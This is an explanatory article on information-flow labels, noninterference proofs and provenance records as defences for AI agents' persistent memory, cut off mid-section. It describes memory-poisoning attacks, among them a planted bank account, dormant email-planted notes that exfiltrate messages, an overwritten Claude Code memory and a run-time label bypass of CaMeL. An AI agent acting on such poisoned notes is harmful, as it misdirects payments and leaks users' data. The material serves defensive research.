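# Formal Verification and Type Systems for Trusted Provenance in AI Agents' Stored Knowledge

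## How an agent stores knowledge and why its origin matters

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and lets it use tools such as search, email or payment. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is text they store in one session and can retrieve in later ones. The provenance of a stored item is the record of where it came from and what it was derived from. Formal verification means stating exactly what a system must or must not do, then using logic rather than trial runs to check that it complies. Applying formal verification to provenance raises the practical question of whether software can automatically check which stored items may steer an agent's actions.

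### The loop and the memory cycle

The program sends the model a user's request and a list of the available tools. If the model's output contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call. All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The contents of the window are lost when the session ends, and the model retains nothing from the session.

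Persistent memory lets an agent carry information from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks on agent memory, describes a cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. Before session *t*, the memory system searches the store from the previous session, M_{t−1}, for items relevant to the new request, x_t. The system adds the search result, c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t), to the request, and the agent begins the task. Afterwards, the system updates the store to M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is the session transcript, including tool outputs. The search function ρ and the update function U differ greatly between products. Some systems keep chunks of the transcript word for word, some use a language model to condense it into short facts, and others build linked notes or graphs.

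The two formulas don't require a system to track who wrote which part of τ_t. U takes the user's request and a stranger's web page together as input and outputs text.

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. Developers add markers to separate their own instructions, the user's turns and the output of tools, and they train models to give the developers' instructions more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the model's response to them is a learned tendency that no other component enforces. The model has no separate channel for data, whereas a database can receive a query and the data to fill into it separately, so that a customer's name never runs as a command.

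In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) treat this as a case of the "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that an outsider steers into misusing its legitimate powers. They argue that memory makes the problem worse because agents put retrieved notes into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the top of the context window. Text that first arrived as a tool's output then reappears where developers have trained the model to look for instructions.

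### A supplier's new bank account

Suppose a small company uses an agent for its purchasing. In March the agent looks up a supplier's delivery times and reads a web page that also gives a "new" bank account for that supplier. It saves a note, in its own words, that the supplier now takes payment at that account. In April someone at the company asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The memory system retrieves the note because it is about that supplier and about payment, and the agent enters the account number into the payment tool.

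Each step looks like the work of a competent assistant. The page contained only a statement, with no hidden command, so a filter that looks for commands finds nothing. The note is in the agent's own store and in its own words, without quotation marks or a web address. The person who asks for the payment in April has no reason to think about a page from March.

TechRadar's August 2026 article *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a very similar scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains a line of invisible text naming a certain firm as the official emergency booking provider, and stores this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the firm.

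### Evidence that poisoned memory works

The early demonstrations gave the attacker a lot of help. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed an attacker who can write directly into the agent's store and whose chosen trigger phrase turns up in the victim's request. With fewer than one stored item in a thousand poisoned, they got the planted items retrieved 82% of the time and report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker's intended action takes place, of 63% end to end. (Their abstract gives an average above 80%.)

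*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary questions and needs no write access to the agent's memory. With a medical records agent, the attacker leads it to produce and store records that link one patient's identifier to another's, so a later question about the first patient brings up data on the second. Across agents for medical records, web shopping and general questions, MINJA planted records in 98.2% of attempts on average and had an attack success rate of 76.8%. It assumes that all users share one memory bank. If each user had a private store, the attacker would first have to get into the victim's account.

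*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to discount the MINJA figures. The study reran the attack on a medical-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six correct records already in it. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. The correct records either displaced the planted ones among the three that the agent retrieves for each question or gave the model a correct pattern to follow. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the success rates rose again to 38% and 27% respectively. The study is small, with one pair of patients and small models, but it raises a fair objection to testing the attack on an empty memory, since an agent in use would already have stored records.

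In later tests, Yang and colleagues therefore loaded five open-source memory systems with about 48 harmless conversations each before introducing a single poisoned tool result. Poisoning became less effective in all five systems and stopped working altogether in one, Letta. In the other four, the attacker still achieved their goal at least once in 13% to 45% of runs, although at most about 5% of later tasks went wrong. Yang and colleagues also found that the poison spread. When an agent acts on a planted note, it writes a new note about what it did. The next search returns both notes, so the instruction starts to look like established practice.

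Das and colleagues built the most demanding test of the group. The attacker can do nothing but send one email to the agent, an email assistant. The note this email plants has to lie dormant until the user mentions money, health, tax, identity or a legal matter, when the agent is meant to forward the user's message to the attacker. An automated search refined each attack email over up to 40 rounds against a copy of the agent, and the researchers then tested it on new cases after 100 harmless sessions.

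| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| List of notes the agent edits itself | 85% | 15% |
| Facts extracted by a language model (Mem0) | 80% | 85% |
| Searchable chunks of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Most recent conversation history, kept in the window | 100% | 60% |

These are attack success rates with no defence in place, and they are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast, since the attacker knows the system prompt and the type of memory. They are also noisy, and results for two of the memory types varied by tens of percentage points when the researchers reshuffled the harmless sessions over 20 trials. Still, success rates did not decline steadily as harmless sessions were added, and they showed nothing like the collapse that Sunil and colleagues saw. Recording where a fact came from does not protect an agent unless the system checks that record before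 the agent acts. Mem0 keeps a history store that tracks the provenance of its facts, yet the attack still succeeded in at least four runs out of five.

Cisco describes the same problem in a shipping product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which kept its notes in files and loaded the first 200 lines of them into the system prompt. Cisco's researchers got a script to run while the agent installed a software package with the user's approval, and the script overwrote the notes for every project on the machine. When asked afterwards where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the shared source code and gave no warning. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, also co-leads work on memory poisoning at OWASP, a software-security community. In the OWASP post *Memory Is a Feature.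 It Is Also an Attack Surface*, he calls the change the right fix for this attack path but doubts that other tools are any better protected.

According to Cisco, Anthropic considers the user on the machine fully trusted, along with any script that runs under the user's account. By that definition, the poisoned notes had a trusted origin. The definition may be too generous, but any automatic check of provenance needs some definition of which origins are trusted.

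Companies have tried to plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft (2026) searched 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. Most of the companies seem to have been respectable businesses, and Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button put the prompt into the assistant's input field as if the user had typed it, so a system that labels text by the channel it came through would label the prompt "user".

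Criminals have come close to poisoning agents' memory. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that malicious software packages planted altered instruction files for coding assistants on developers' machines. But people write those files for an agent; they are not notes that the agent wrote for itself. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. That seems a reasonable reading of the public record.

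### Three meanings of "trusted"

People who call a stored note "trusted" may be referring to its origin, its authority or its truth. Its origin is the source or channel through which it entered the system, whether the user, a tool, the agent itself or the outside world. Its authority is what it is allowed to do, such as inform an answer or set the account number in a payment.

A memory's authority often doesn't match its accuracy. If the user mistypes an account number, the entry is wrong despite having the best possible origin and full authority. A stranger's web page can have the right number, because suppliers do change banks. The prompts that Microsoft collected depend on people or agents confusing authority with accuracy. A claim about reliability comes in through the user's channel and, if the agent stores it, gains authority over future recommendations. Habler, interviewed in Help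 Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, says that companies often mistake the permanence of a memory for its accuracy.

Formal methods can check where data came from and who authorized its use. For example, they can prove that no account number from an outside source reaches the payment tool without a person's confirmation. They cannot prove who owns the account, so the rule delays a supplier's legitimate change of bank as well as a fraudulent one. Someone has to phone the supplier to find out which it is.

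Having a language model judge each note on its content is not a reliable substitute for recording where the note came from. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that scored notes between 0 and 1 by combining a model's assessment with checks for suspicious patterns. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the filter rejected all 23 candidate notes and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 notes, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were poisoned. Better judges will do better, but a well-written false note can match a true one in everything a reader could check from the text. The note's origin is part of its history and does not change with the wording.

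### What the formal methods do

The starting point is a specification, a statement of what must always or never happen that is precise enough for a machine to evaluate. For the purchasing agent, the rule might be that no payment goes to an account number that came from the outside world unless a person has confirmed that number. Someone has to decide what the rule should be and define words like "came from" and "confirmed" exactly. No tool does this, and proving that an agent follows the wrong rule is of little use.

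A type system sorts the values in a program into types and rejects any code that uses a value of the wrong type, usually before the program runs. A programmer could give text from the web one type and confirmed account numbers another, and write the payment function to accept only confirmed account numbers. Code that passes a number from a web page straight to the payment function would then fail to compile. This check requires the program's source code, with correct types wherever outside text enters.

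Model checking automatically searches every state of a formal model for violations of a stated property. The "model" here is a simplified description of a system, not a language model. In the supplier case, it would describe notes, sessions, retrievals and payments, and the tool would try every order in which they can occur. The tool either finds no violation or returns the exact sequence of steps that leads to one, which is often the most useful result for a designer. Model checking requires the property to check and a description of the system, normally one small enough to search completely.

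A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. People or other programs have to write the formal definitions, the theorem and the complete proof. A proof can cover any number of notes and sessions, whereas a search has to stop at some size. Das and colleagues give a short general proof, written by hand, for a rule that blocks their email assistant from sending anything once untrusted text has entered the session. In their tests, the rule reduced attack success to zero but also stopped the assistant from answering an email it had just read.

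These methods can establish little about the language model itself, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no one can translate into rules. The usual approach is to assume that the model may output anything and to apply the methods to the monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model that assigns labels and enforces rules on them. For the purchasing agent, the monitor must label the March note, and that label must still be attached in April, when the payment tool needs an account number.

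## Integrity labels, type systems and noninterference

An integrity label is a mark on a value showing how far the system trusts the value's sources. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the monitor labels the March note U, it also needs rules for what happens to the label when the agent copies the note, summarises it or bases a decision on it. Computer scientists worked out most of these rules in the 1970s and 1980s, often with military computers in mind. They mainly wanted to stop secrets from leaking, but nearly all of the mathematics also applies to protecting a system from bad data.

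### Levels for whole programs

The Biba model of 1977 gives every program and every file an integrity level. A program may read only from files at its own level or higher, and may write only to files at its own level or lower. Information therefore cannot move from a lower-level file to a higher-level one, even through a chain of programs. Under these rules, an agent with a high enough level to make payments could not open the supplier's web page.

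A more lenient variant, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's level to that of the least trusted file it has read. The agent could open the page but would then lose the payment tool. Its level can't rise again until a restart, so it can lock itself out of files it needs for its job. The rule that Das and colleagues tested on their email assistant is in effect a low-water mark with two levels, which is why it caused the same problem. With persistent memory, even a restart may not help for long, because the first search of the next session can retrieve the untrusted note again.

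Labelling individual values instead of whole programs avoids some of this. One session can then hold both the stranger's account number and the user's own, and the monitor can reject the stranger's while accepting the user's.

### Combining labels

Once values have labels, the results of computations need them too, and the standard way to assign them comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model has a relation between labels, which later authors write A ⊑ B, meaning that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Its join operation, A ⊔ B, gives the label of anything computed from an A value and a B value. For integrity, trusted data (T) may flow anywhere, but untrusted data (U) must stay out of trusted places, so T ⊑ U holds and U ⊑ T does not. The joins are T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, so anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted.

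Denning argued that any consistent policy must follow these rules. If a program may copy a to b and then b to c, a policy that forbids copying a directly to c is incoherent, because the outcome is the same. The flow relation must therefore be transitive. If a program may compute c := a + b, it must also be allowed to run c := a, because that is the same computation with b set to zero. So each input's label must be able to flow to the result's label. And if a and b may each flow into c separately, a program can store them there one after the other and multiply them there, so their combination must be allowed to flow into c as well. The join is therefore the least upper bound of two labels, the lowest label that both can flow to. A finite set of labels with a lowest element and a join for every pair is a lattice, hence the title. Because flow is transitive, a sequence of operations is secure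 if each operation is secure, so a tool can check a program one line at a time.

Labels can carry more than one bit of information. Denning gives the example of records marked with any combination of "medical", "financial" and "criminal", where the join of two labels is the union of the two sets. An agent's notes could similarly be labelled with sets of origins. The March note would have the label {web}, and a note that merges it with something the user typed would have {user, web}. The payment tool could then refuse any account number whose label contains "web". The drawback is that joins only ever add origins. A store that keeps merging old notes into new ones will drift towards labelling every note with every origin, at which point a gate can't use the labels to distinguish between notes.

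### Explicit and implicit flows

An assignment such as b := a copies a directly into b, which Denning calls an explicit flow. Her example of an implicit flow is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", run when b is initially nonzero. No line copies a into b, but anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the condition is false and the assignment never runs.

In the supplier case, suppose the company has two accounts on file for the supplier, both entered by its own staff:

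```
if mentions_new_bank(note) then pay_to := account_B
                           else pay_to := account_A
```

Both account numbers are trusted, but the stranger who wrote the web page decides which one the agent pays. A table lookup with an untrusted index has the same effect. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* includes a short program that leaks a secret by using it as an array index. If an agent runs `pay_to := accounts[i]` with `i` taken from a web page, the page's author can choose among the trusted entries, so the result's label has to include the label of `i`.

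To catch implicit flows, a checker keeps a label for the program's current position, called the program-counter label or pc. Denning credits the idea to Fenton, who designed an abstract machine that raises this label on entering a branch and restores it on leaving. Two rules do most of the work:

- **Assignment.** With program-counter label pc, the statement x := e is allowed if label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x).
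- **Branching.** With program-counter label pc, the statement "if e then c₁ else c₂" is allowed if both c₁ and c₂ are allowed with the program-counter label pc ⊔ label(e).

In the two-account program, the condition depends on the note, so the pc inside both branches is U. Each assignment to pay_to then needs U ⊑ T, which is false, so the checker rejects the program. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) turned rules of this kind into an ordinary type system, which achieves the same effect without an explicit pc. Each command has a type recording the lowest label among the variables it assigns to, and a branch is well typed only if its condition's label can flow to that type.

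The original supplier story fits in four lines, with the label of each variable on the right:

```
1  page    := fetch(supplier_site)     page    : U
2  note    := summarise(page)          note    : U
3  account := find_number(note)        account : U
4  pay_to  := account                  pay_to  : T
```

There are no branches, so the pc is T throughout. Lines 1 to 3 move untrusted data into untrusted variables, and the checker accepts them. (It treats the language model in line 2 like any other function, so the result takes the label of the input.) Line 4 needs U ⊔ T ⊑ T, and since U ⊔ T is U, the checker rejects it. Declaring account as T only moves the error to line 3. The checker accepts the whole program only if the programmer declares the output of fetch, and everything computed from it, to be trusted. That declaration would be false, and no type checker can detect that.

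In the real agent, lines 1 and 2 run in March and lines 3 and 4 in April. Denning's model allows two ways to keep the note's label until April. A variable can have a fixed label, which for an agent would mean a separate store for untrusted notes, or the label can change with the variable's contents, which would mean saving a tag with every note.

Fixed labels allow checking before the program runs. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, described such a check in 1977 and judged it simple enough to add to most existing compilers. A monitor that updates tags only while the program runs has a harder time with implicit flows, because it sees just the branch that the program takes. The following program starts with tmp and use_new both true and labelled T, and new_bank is an untrusted yes-or-no value taken from the page:

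```
if new_bank then tmp := false
if tmp then use_new := false
```

If new_bank is true, the first line sets tmp to false and tags it U. The second line then does nothing, so use_new stays true and keeps its T tag. If new_bank is false, the first line does nothing, so tmp stays true with its T tag, and the second line sets use_new to false, also tagged T. Either way, use_new ends up equal to new_bank but tagged T. A static checker catches this because it examines both branches, whether or not they run. The trick goes back to Fenton, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that it still works against CaMeL, a well-known defence for AI agents that tracks labels at run time.

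### What the labels guarantee

A proof that a program handles its labels correctly is worth little unless correct labels guarantee something about behaviour. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, provided a definition of security that does not mention labels. They describe a system as a machine with users, states, commands and outputs. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Let ⟦w⟧ᵤ be the output that user u sees after w. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

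⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P_G(w)⟧ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In the supplier case, G would be the strangers who edit web pages and G′ the bank that receives payment orders. Noninterference holds if deleting everything the strangers did would not change the orders the bank receives.

Volpano and colleagues proved that their type system guarantees noninterference. Earlier attempts had attached a tag to every value in the mathematical description of a running program, then shown that the static check agreed with the tags. Volpano and colleagues objected that this left open whether the tags were right, and their theorem refers only to what the program computes. Applied to integrity, it covers any well-typed program run from any two starting memories that agree on all the trusted variables, however much the untrusted ones differ. If both runs finish, the final memories also agree on all the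 trusted variables. So whatever an attacker writes on the web page, the final value of pay_to is the same.

The proof uses two lemmas. First, an expression with label T reads only trusted variables, so it has the same value in both runs. Second, a command that the checker accepts under an untrusted condition does not assign to any trusted variable, so the trusted variables still match even if the two runs take different branches.

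Because the guarantee applies only when both runs finish, untrusted data can still affect whether a program finishes. A program may loop for as long as the web page contains a certain word, then set pay_to to the account on file. The checker accepts this because the loop changes nothing trusted. A stranger who controls the page can therefore block the payment at will but cannot redirect it. For a purchasing agent, this weakness is probably acceptable, though still a nuisance.

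Randomness is a bigger obstacle for agents. Volpano and colleagues point out that a random number generator breaks their theorem, because two runs from identical memories can then end differently. Language models normally sample their output at random, so the 1996 result does not cover a program that calls one. Garby and colleagues define a small programming language for agents, prove a probabilistic version of noninterference for it, and check the proofs in Lean. Neither theorem rules out leaks through whether a program finishes.

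The checker rejects some harmless programs because it compares labels, not values. If both branches of an untrusted condition assign the same account to pay_to, the program fails the check even though the page has no influence on the result. A program that always pays the same wrong account, whatever the page contains, satisfies noninterference. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, explains that integrity differs from secrecy here because a program must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad data without reading any. A language model that misremembers an account number introduces bad data in this way, and no label on its inputs will reveal the mistake.

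### Letting some untrusted data through

Strict noninterference is too strong for most useful systems. If a person sees a supplier's new account number on the screen and clicks "confirm", the number in the payment order still came from the web page. A different page would have produced a different order, which counts as interference under the definition. The same difficulty arises with secrets, because a login screen has to reveal whether a guess was right, and that depends on the password.

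The usual remedy is endorsement, a deliberate, authorised step that raises an untrusted value to a more trusted label. Declassification is the corresponding step for secrecy, and makes secret data public. Both are exceptions to the rules, and they weaken the guarantees. Volpano and colleagues discuss an early operator called "trust", which turned any untrusted value into a trusted one. They concluded that adding it to their language would rule out their theorem, and that it was hard to describe what the analysis would still guarantee. Goguen and Meseguer had made a similar complaint about "trusted processes", components with permission to break the policy, and wanted designers to state exactly what such components may do.

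In the language of *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017), if two runs of a well-typed program differ in a way that noninterference would forbid, the program must have endorsed or declassified the data in question. An auditor can therefore concentrate on the lines that contain one of these steps. The type system also limits where the steps may occur.

Endorsement requires a trusted program counter, so untrusted data cannot decide whether the endorsement happens. The checker rejects this program, because the page would be vouching for itself:

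```
if page_says_verified then pay_to := endorse(account, T)
```

Replacing the condition with a person's confirmation makes the program acceptable only if the monitor treats the person's click as new trusted input. The designer has to make that decision explicitly, because the click answers a question that contained a stranger's number. The type system does not require confirmation and would also accept an endorsement made without consulting anyone. A designer who wants a person involved has to make endorsement available only inside the function that asks for confirmation. That function then becomes part of the trusted base, the components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

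Steve Zdancewic, Andrew Myers and Andrei Sabelfeld developed a condition for releasing secrets called robust declassification. As Cecchetti and colleagues explain it, an attacker must have no influence over what a program releases: if one attack does not reveal a secret, no other attack may reveal it either. To enforce this, the checker demands that both the data to be released and the decision to release it be sufficiently trusted. Suppose the purchasing agent may send a supplier one field from the company's records:

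```
send(supplier, declassify(records[field]))
```

The checker accepts the program if the user chose the field. It rejects the program if the field's name came from the supplier's email, because the supplier could then ask for the delivery address or the online banking password.

Cecchetti and colleagues noticed that endorsement needs a matching condition, which existing languages lacked. Their example is a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can cheat even though every step passes the type checkers of the time. Alice submits a bid that nobody can read until both bidders agree to open it. The older rules let Bob compute with her sealed bid as long as the result stays sealed, so he submits Alice's bid plus one. The auctioneer, whom both bidders trust, endorses Bob's sealed bid and opens both, and Bob wins without having known what Alice bid.

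The new condition, transparent endorsement, allows a program to endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could have read it. In the type system, a label has a confidentiality part, written with →, and an integrity part, written with ←. Endorsing a value from label ℓ′ to label ℓ requires

ℓ′← ⊑ ℓ← ⊔ ∇((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)→),

where ∇ converts a level of secrecy into the level of integrity belonging to the same people. Bob's bid has Bob's integrity alone, B←, but the secrecy of Alice and Bob together, (A ∧ B)→. The auctioneer wants to raise its integrity to (A ∧ B)←. The right-hand side works out as (A ∧ B)←, and data that only Bob vouches for may not flow to a place that needs both of them, so the checker rejects the endorsement. If each bid is secret to its own bidder instead, the right-hand side for Bob's bid becomes B← and the endorsement goes through. Bob can then no longer build his bid from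 Alice's, because anything he computes from it would be secret to her.

Combining the two conditions gives nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where a malleable cipher lets an attacker turn one encrypted message into a related one without decrypting it. Robust declassification alone gives a guarantee only for programs that never endorse anything, and transparent endorsement only for programs that never declassify. The combined theorem covers every well-typed program in the language. Under both conditions, a program may neither publish nor start trusting data that is both secret and untrusted. This could severely restrict an agent whose notes mix company records with text from the web.

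### Why one run is not enough

Suppose an agent's log shows that it read a web page containing account number 4471 and then paid that account. The agent may have copied the number from the page, or it may have used the company's own records, which happen to contain the same number. The log is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires comparing this run with one in which the page contains a different number, to see whether the agent pays a different account.

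Unlike noninterference, an ordinary invariant such as "The agent never pays an account that is missing from the approved list" is a statement about single runs, so one bad log is enough to refute it. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on sets of runs. They call a requirement k-safety if any violation can be shown with at most k finite runs, and noninterference is 2-safety. Cecchetti and colleagues show that robust declassification, transparent endorsement and nonmalleable information flow are all 4-safety. For robust declassification, changing the secret between runs reveals whether the program releases anything, and changing the attack reveals whether the attacker can influence the release. Testing both requires pairing each of two secrets with each of two attacks, which makes four runs.

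A monitor observes only one run, so it cannot test noninterference directly. Instead, it enforces a stricter rule about labels, which can be checked on a single run, and relies on a proof that programs obeying the rule are noninterfering. The guarantee therefore depends on that soundness theorem, and because the rule is stricter than noninterference, the monitor rejects the harmless program with two identical branches. An automatic search for violations can instead model two copies of the system side by side, give them different untrusted inputs and look for a state in which their trusted outputs differ, but it has many more states to search.

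### Use in real software

Myers (1999), in *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control*, set out the approach behind Jif, an extension of Java and the best-known language of this kind. In its decentralized label model, each owner of a piece of data attaches their own list of permitted readers, so no single authority sets policy for everybody. A program can relax an owner's restriction only with that owner's authority. The Jif compiler does most of the checking and leaves some to run time. Jif also enforces robust declassification, but that did not prevent the problem with endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues wrote a password checker in Jif's style that the older rules accept, even though faulty or malicious code could pass it the real password as the "guess" and log in somebody who did not know it.

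LIO is a Haskell library that checks labels while the program runs. It follows the low-water mark approach by keeping one current label for the whole computation, raising it whenever the program reads more restricted data, and refusing any later write that the label forbids. To limit this effect, LIO lets a program do risky work in a separate computation and hold the result as a sealed value, so the main computation's label changes only if it opens that value. Cecchetti and colleagues built their rules into Flame, also a Haskell library, which checks labels during compilation. They adapted a small web application to show that the rules are usable.

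The most thorough proof about working software concerns seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code meets its specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code and hardware are correct. The work took roughly twenty person-years. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, then presented what they believe to be the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel, covering 8,830 lines of C. A later overview by Klein, Andronick and colleagues adds a proof that the compiled binary matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct.

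According to NICTA's *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification* (2013), slides from the research centre behind the project, seL4's information-flow proof establishes confidentiality, a separate proof establishes integrity, and together they establish isolation between programs. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* illustrates the purpose of this isolation with a device that connects one terminal to several networks of different classification without letting information pass between them. The information-flow proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns something from how long another takes. Denning's model similarly excludes signals that a process sends by affecting the system's load.

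A kernel like seL4 could protect an agent's monitor and its labels from a script like the one Cisco's researchers used to overwrite Claude Code's notes, provided the script ran in a separate compartment. The kernel could not distinguish between notes inside the agent's own compartment, because the proof treats whatever happens there as arbitrary computation.

Few programmers outside research took up languages like Jif, and the theory suggests several likely reasons. Labels have to cover everything a program touches, including libraries written without labels in mind. The checker rejects some harmless code, so programmers add endorsements to get their work done, and each endorsement is an exception that someone has to review. Every new language feature also needs its own rule and proof. Volpano and colleagues found procedures and arrays fairly easy to add, but they had no satisfactory treatment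 of randomness or "trust". The benefit of labels is also hard to see, since a program without them passes the same functional tests.

This tradeoff may be different for agents, because a developer can put the labels in a small monitor around the tools and leave the rest of the application alone. So far, the evidence is mixed on how much this reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes in the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test suite for attacks on agents. Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with the checks off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. This result comes from one set of banking tasks and was reported by the system's designers.

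## What derivation records and signatures can establish

A label such as {user, web} lists a note's sources but doesn't show how the agent combined them. An account number deserves trust if the agent could have found it in the company's own records, even if a web page also gave it, but not if the agent needed the web page to find it. Database researchers studied this distinction long before AI agents existed, because a query can also merge rows from sources of unequal quality.

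### Provenance as algebra

Suppose the purchasing agent can find a supplier's account number in two ways. It can take the supplier's registration number from the company's contract records (row x) and look that up in a trade directory (row y), or it can copy the account number from a web page (row z). *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced a notation in which the account number's provenance is xy + z.

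In the scheme of Green and colleagues, every row of a table carries a tag. A query that joins two rows multiplies their tags, and a query that reaches the same row by different routes adds the tags from each route. The tag 0 marks an absent row, and 1 marks a row that nobody is tracking. Green and colleagues proved that a list of standard identities for database queries, such as the freedom to reorder joins, holds for tagged tables exactly when the tags form a commutative semiring, which is a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow the rules of school algebra, without subtraction or division. Database software uses these identities to rearrange queries for speed. If the tags broke them, the same query could get different provenance depending on how the software ran it.

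Polynomials are the most general tags of this kind. A database can compute them once, and anyone can later substitute values for the variables and choose operations for + and · that suit the question. Green and colleagues proved that this gives the same result as carrying the values through the query from the start. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, lists several such choices, and here are four of them applied to the supplier's account number:

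| Question | · becomes | + becomes | Values of x, y, z | xy + z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it trusted? | and | or | yes, yes, no | yes |
| How many derivations does it have? | × | + | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| How confident is the best derivation? | × | maximum | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.72 |
| How secret is it? | stricter level | laxer level | public, secret, confidential | confidential |

In the first row, the account number counts as trusted although an untrusted page is among its sources. Denning's join would label it untrusted. The polynomial is more useful here, and it is sound because deleting the page sets z to 0 and leaves xy. The agent would have found the same number without the page.

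A flat list of sources isn't enough to determine whether a result still holds when one source is untrustworthy. Green and colleagues give an example of two query results derived from the same two rows, r and s, with provenance polynomials 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs. If r turns out to be untrustworthy, the first result still follows from s alone, but the second loses its support because every term contains r.

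Polynomials could also help with the self-reinforcing notes that Yang and colleagues observed. Suppose the planted note has provenance w, for the web page, and the agent's later note about acting on it has provenance wu, where u is the user's request. A search that finds both gets w + wu. Both terms contain w, so setting w to 0 removes them both, even though the sum looks like two pieces of support. Some of the semirings that Tannen lists also obey an absorption law, a + ab = a, which reduces w + wu to w.

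This works only because both notes carry the same variable. If a second website copied the number from the first and the system gives that site its own variable, v, the record becomes w + v. Counting derivations then gives 2, because addition counts each alternative in full, whether or not the alternatives share a source.

Dependence between sources can have a large effect on probabilities. Suppose x, y and z are independently correct with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. At least one of the two routes then gives the right number with probability 1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.6) = 0.888. If the web page's author had copied the number that the other route gives, the page could be right only when that route was right, and the probability would fall to 0.72. Green and colleagues state the independence assumption in their probabilistic example, but someone has to establish it outside the database.

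ProvSQL, a PostgreSQL database extension documented on PGXN, can return a result's polynomial along with the result. Tannen puts the overhead of an earlier system, ORCHESTRA, at about 30%. He also says that in 2017 it was still unclear how to track negative information. For a purchasing agent, that would include having found no fraud warning about a supplier.

The rules also cover only joins, unions and a few similar operations. They don't cover condensing a web page into a note, so they don't determine the note's polynomial. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, by James Cheney, Amal Ahmed and Umut Acar, proposes a definition based on how changes to the input affect the output. Each part of the output must carry the tag of every part of the input that could affect it, which is close to applying noninterference to each part separately. The paper proves that no algorithm can compute the smallest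 correct set of tags in general, so tools have to use sets that may include unnecessary tags.

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard for exchanging provenance between systems. A PROV record is a graph of entities (such as a note), activities (such as writing a summary) and the people or programs responsible for them. A companion document, PROV-CONSTRAINTS, gives rules that software can check. For instance, nothing may be both an entity and an activity, and no activity may use an entity before that entity exists. A checker would reject a record in which the March note derives from a page that first existed in April. But it would accept a record that falsely names the user, instead of the web page, as the note's source, because that record is still consistent.

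### From a hash to an attestation

A verifier also needs evidence that a provenance record is genuine. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* compares an agent's stored context to packaged software. Both have producers, versions, dependencies and consumers. Engineers have developed a series of checks for software packages, and a verifier learns a little more from each one.

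A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. If a downloaded package matches a published hash, the verifier knows that it contains the same bytes somebody hashed. Only someone with the private key can produce a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the key's owner, or someone who stole the key, signed exactly these bytes, but neither the signature nor the hash shows how the package was made.

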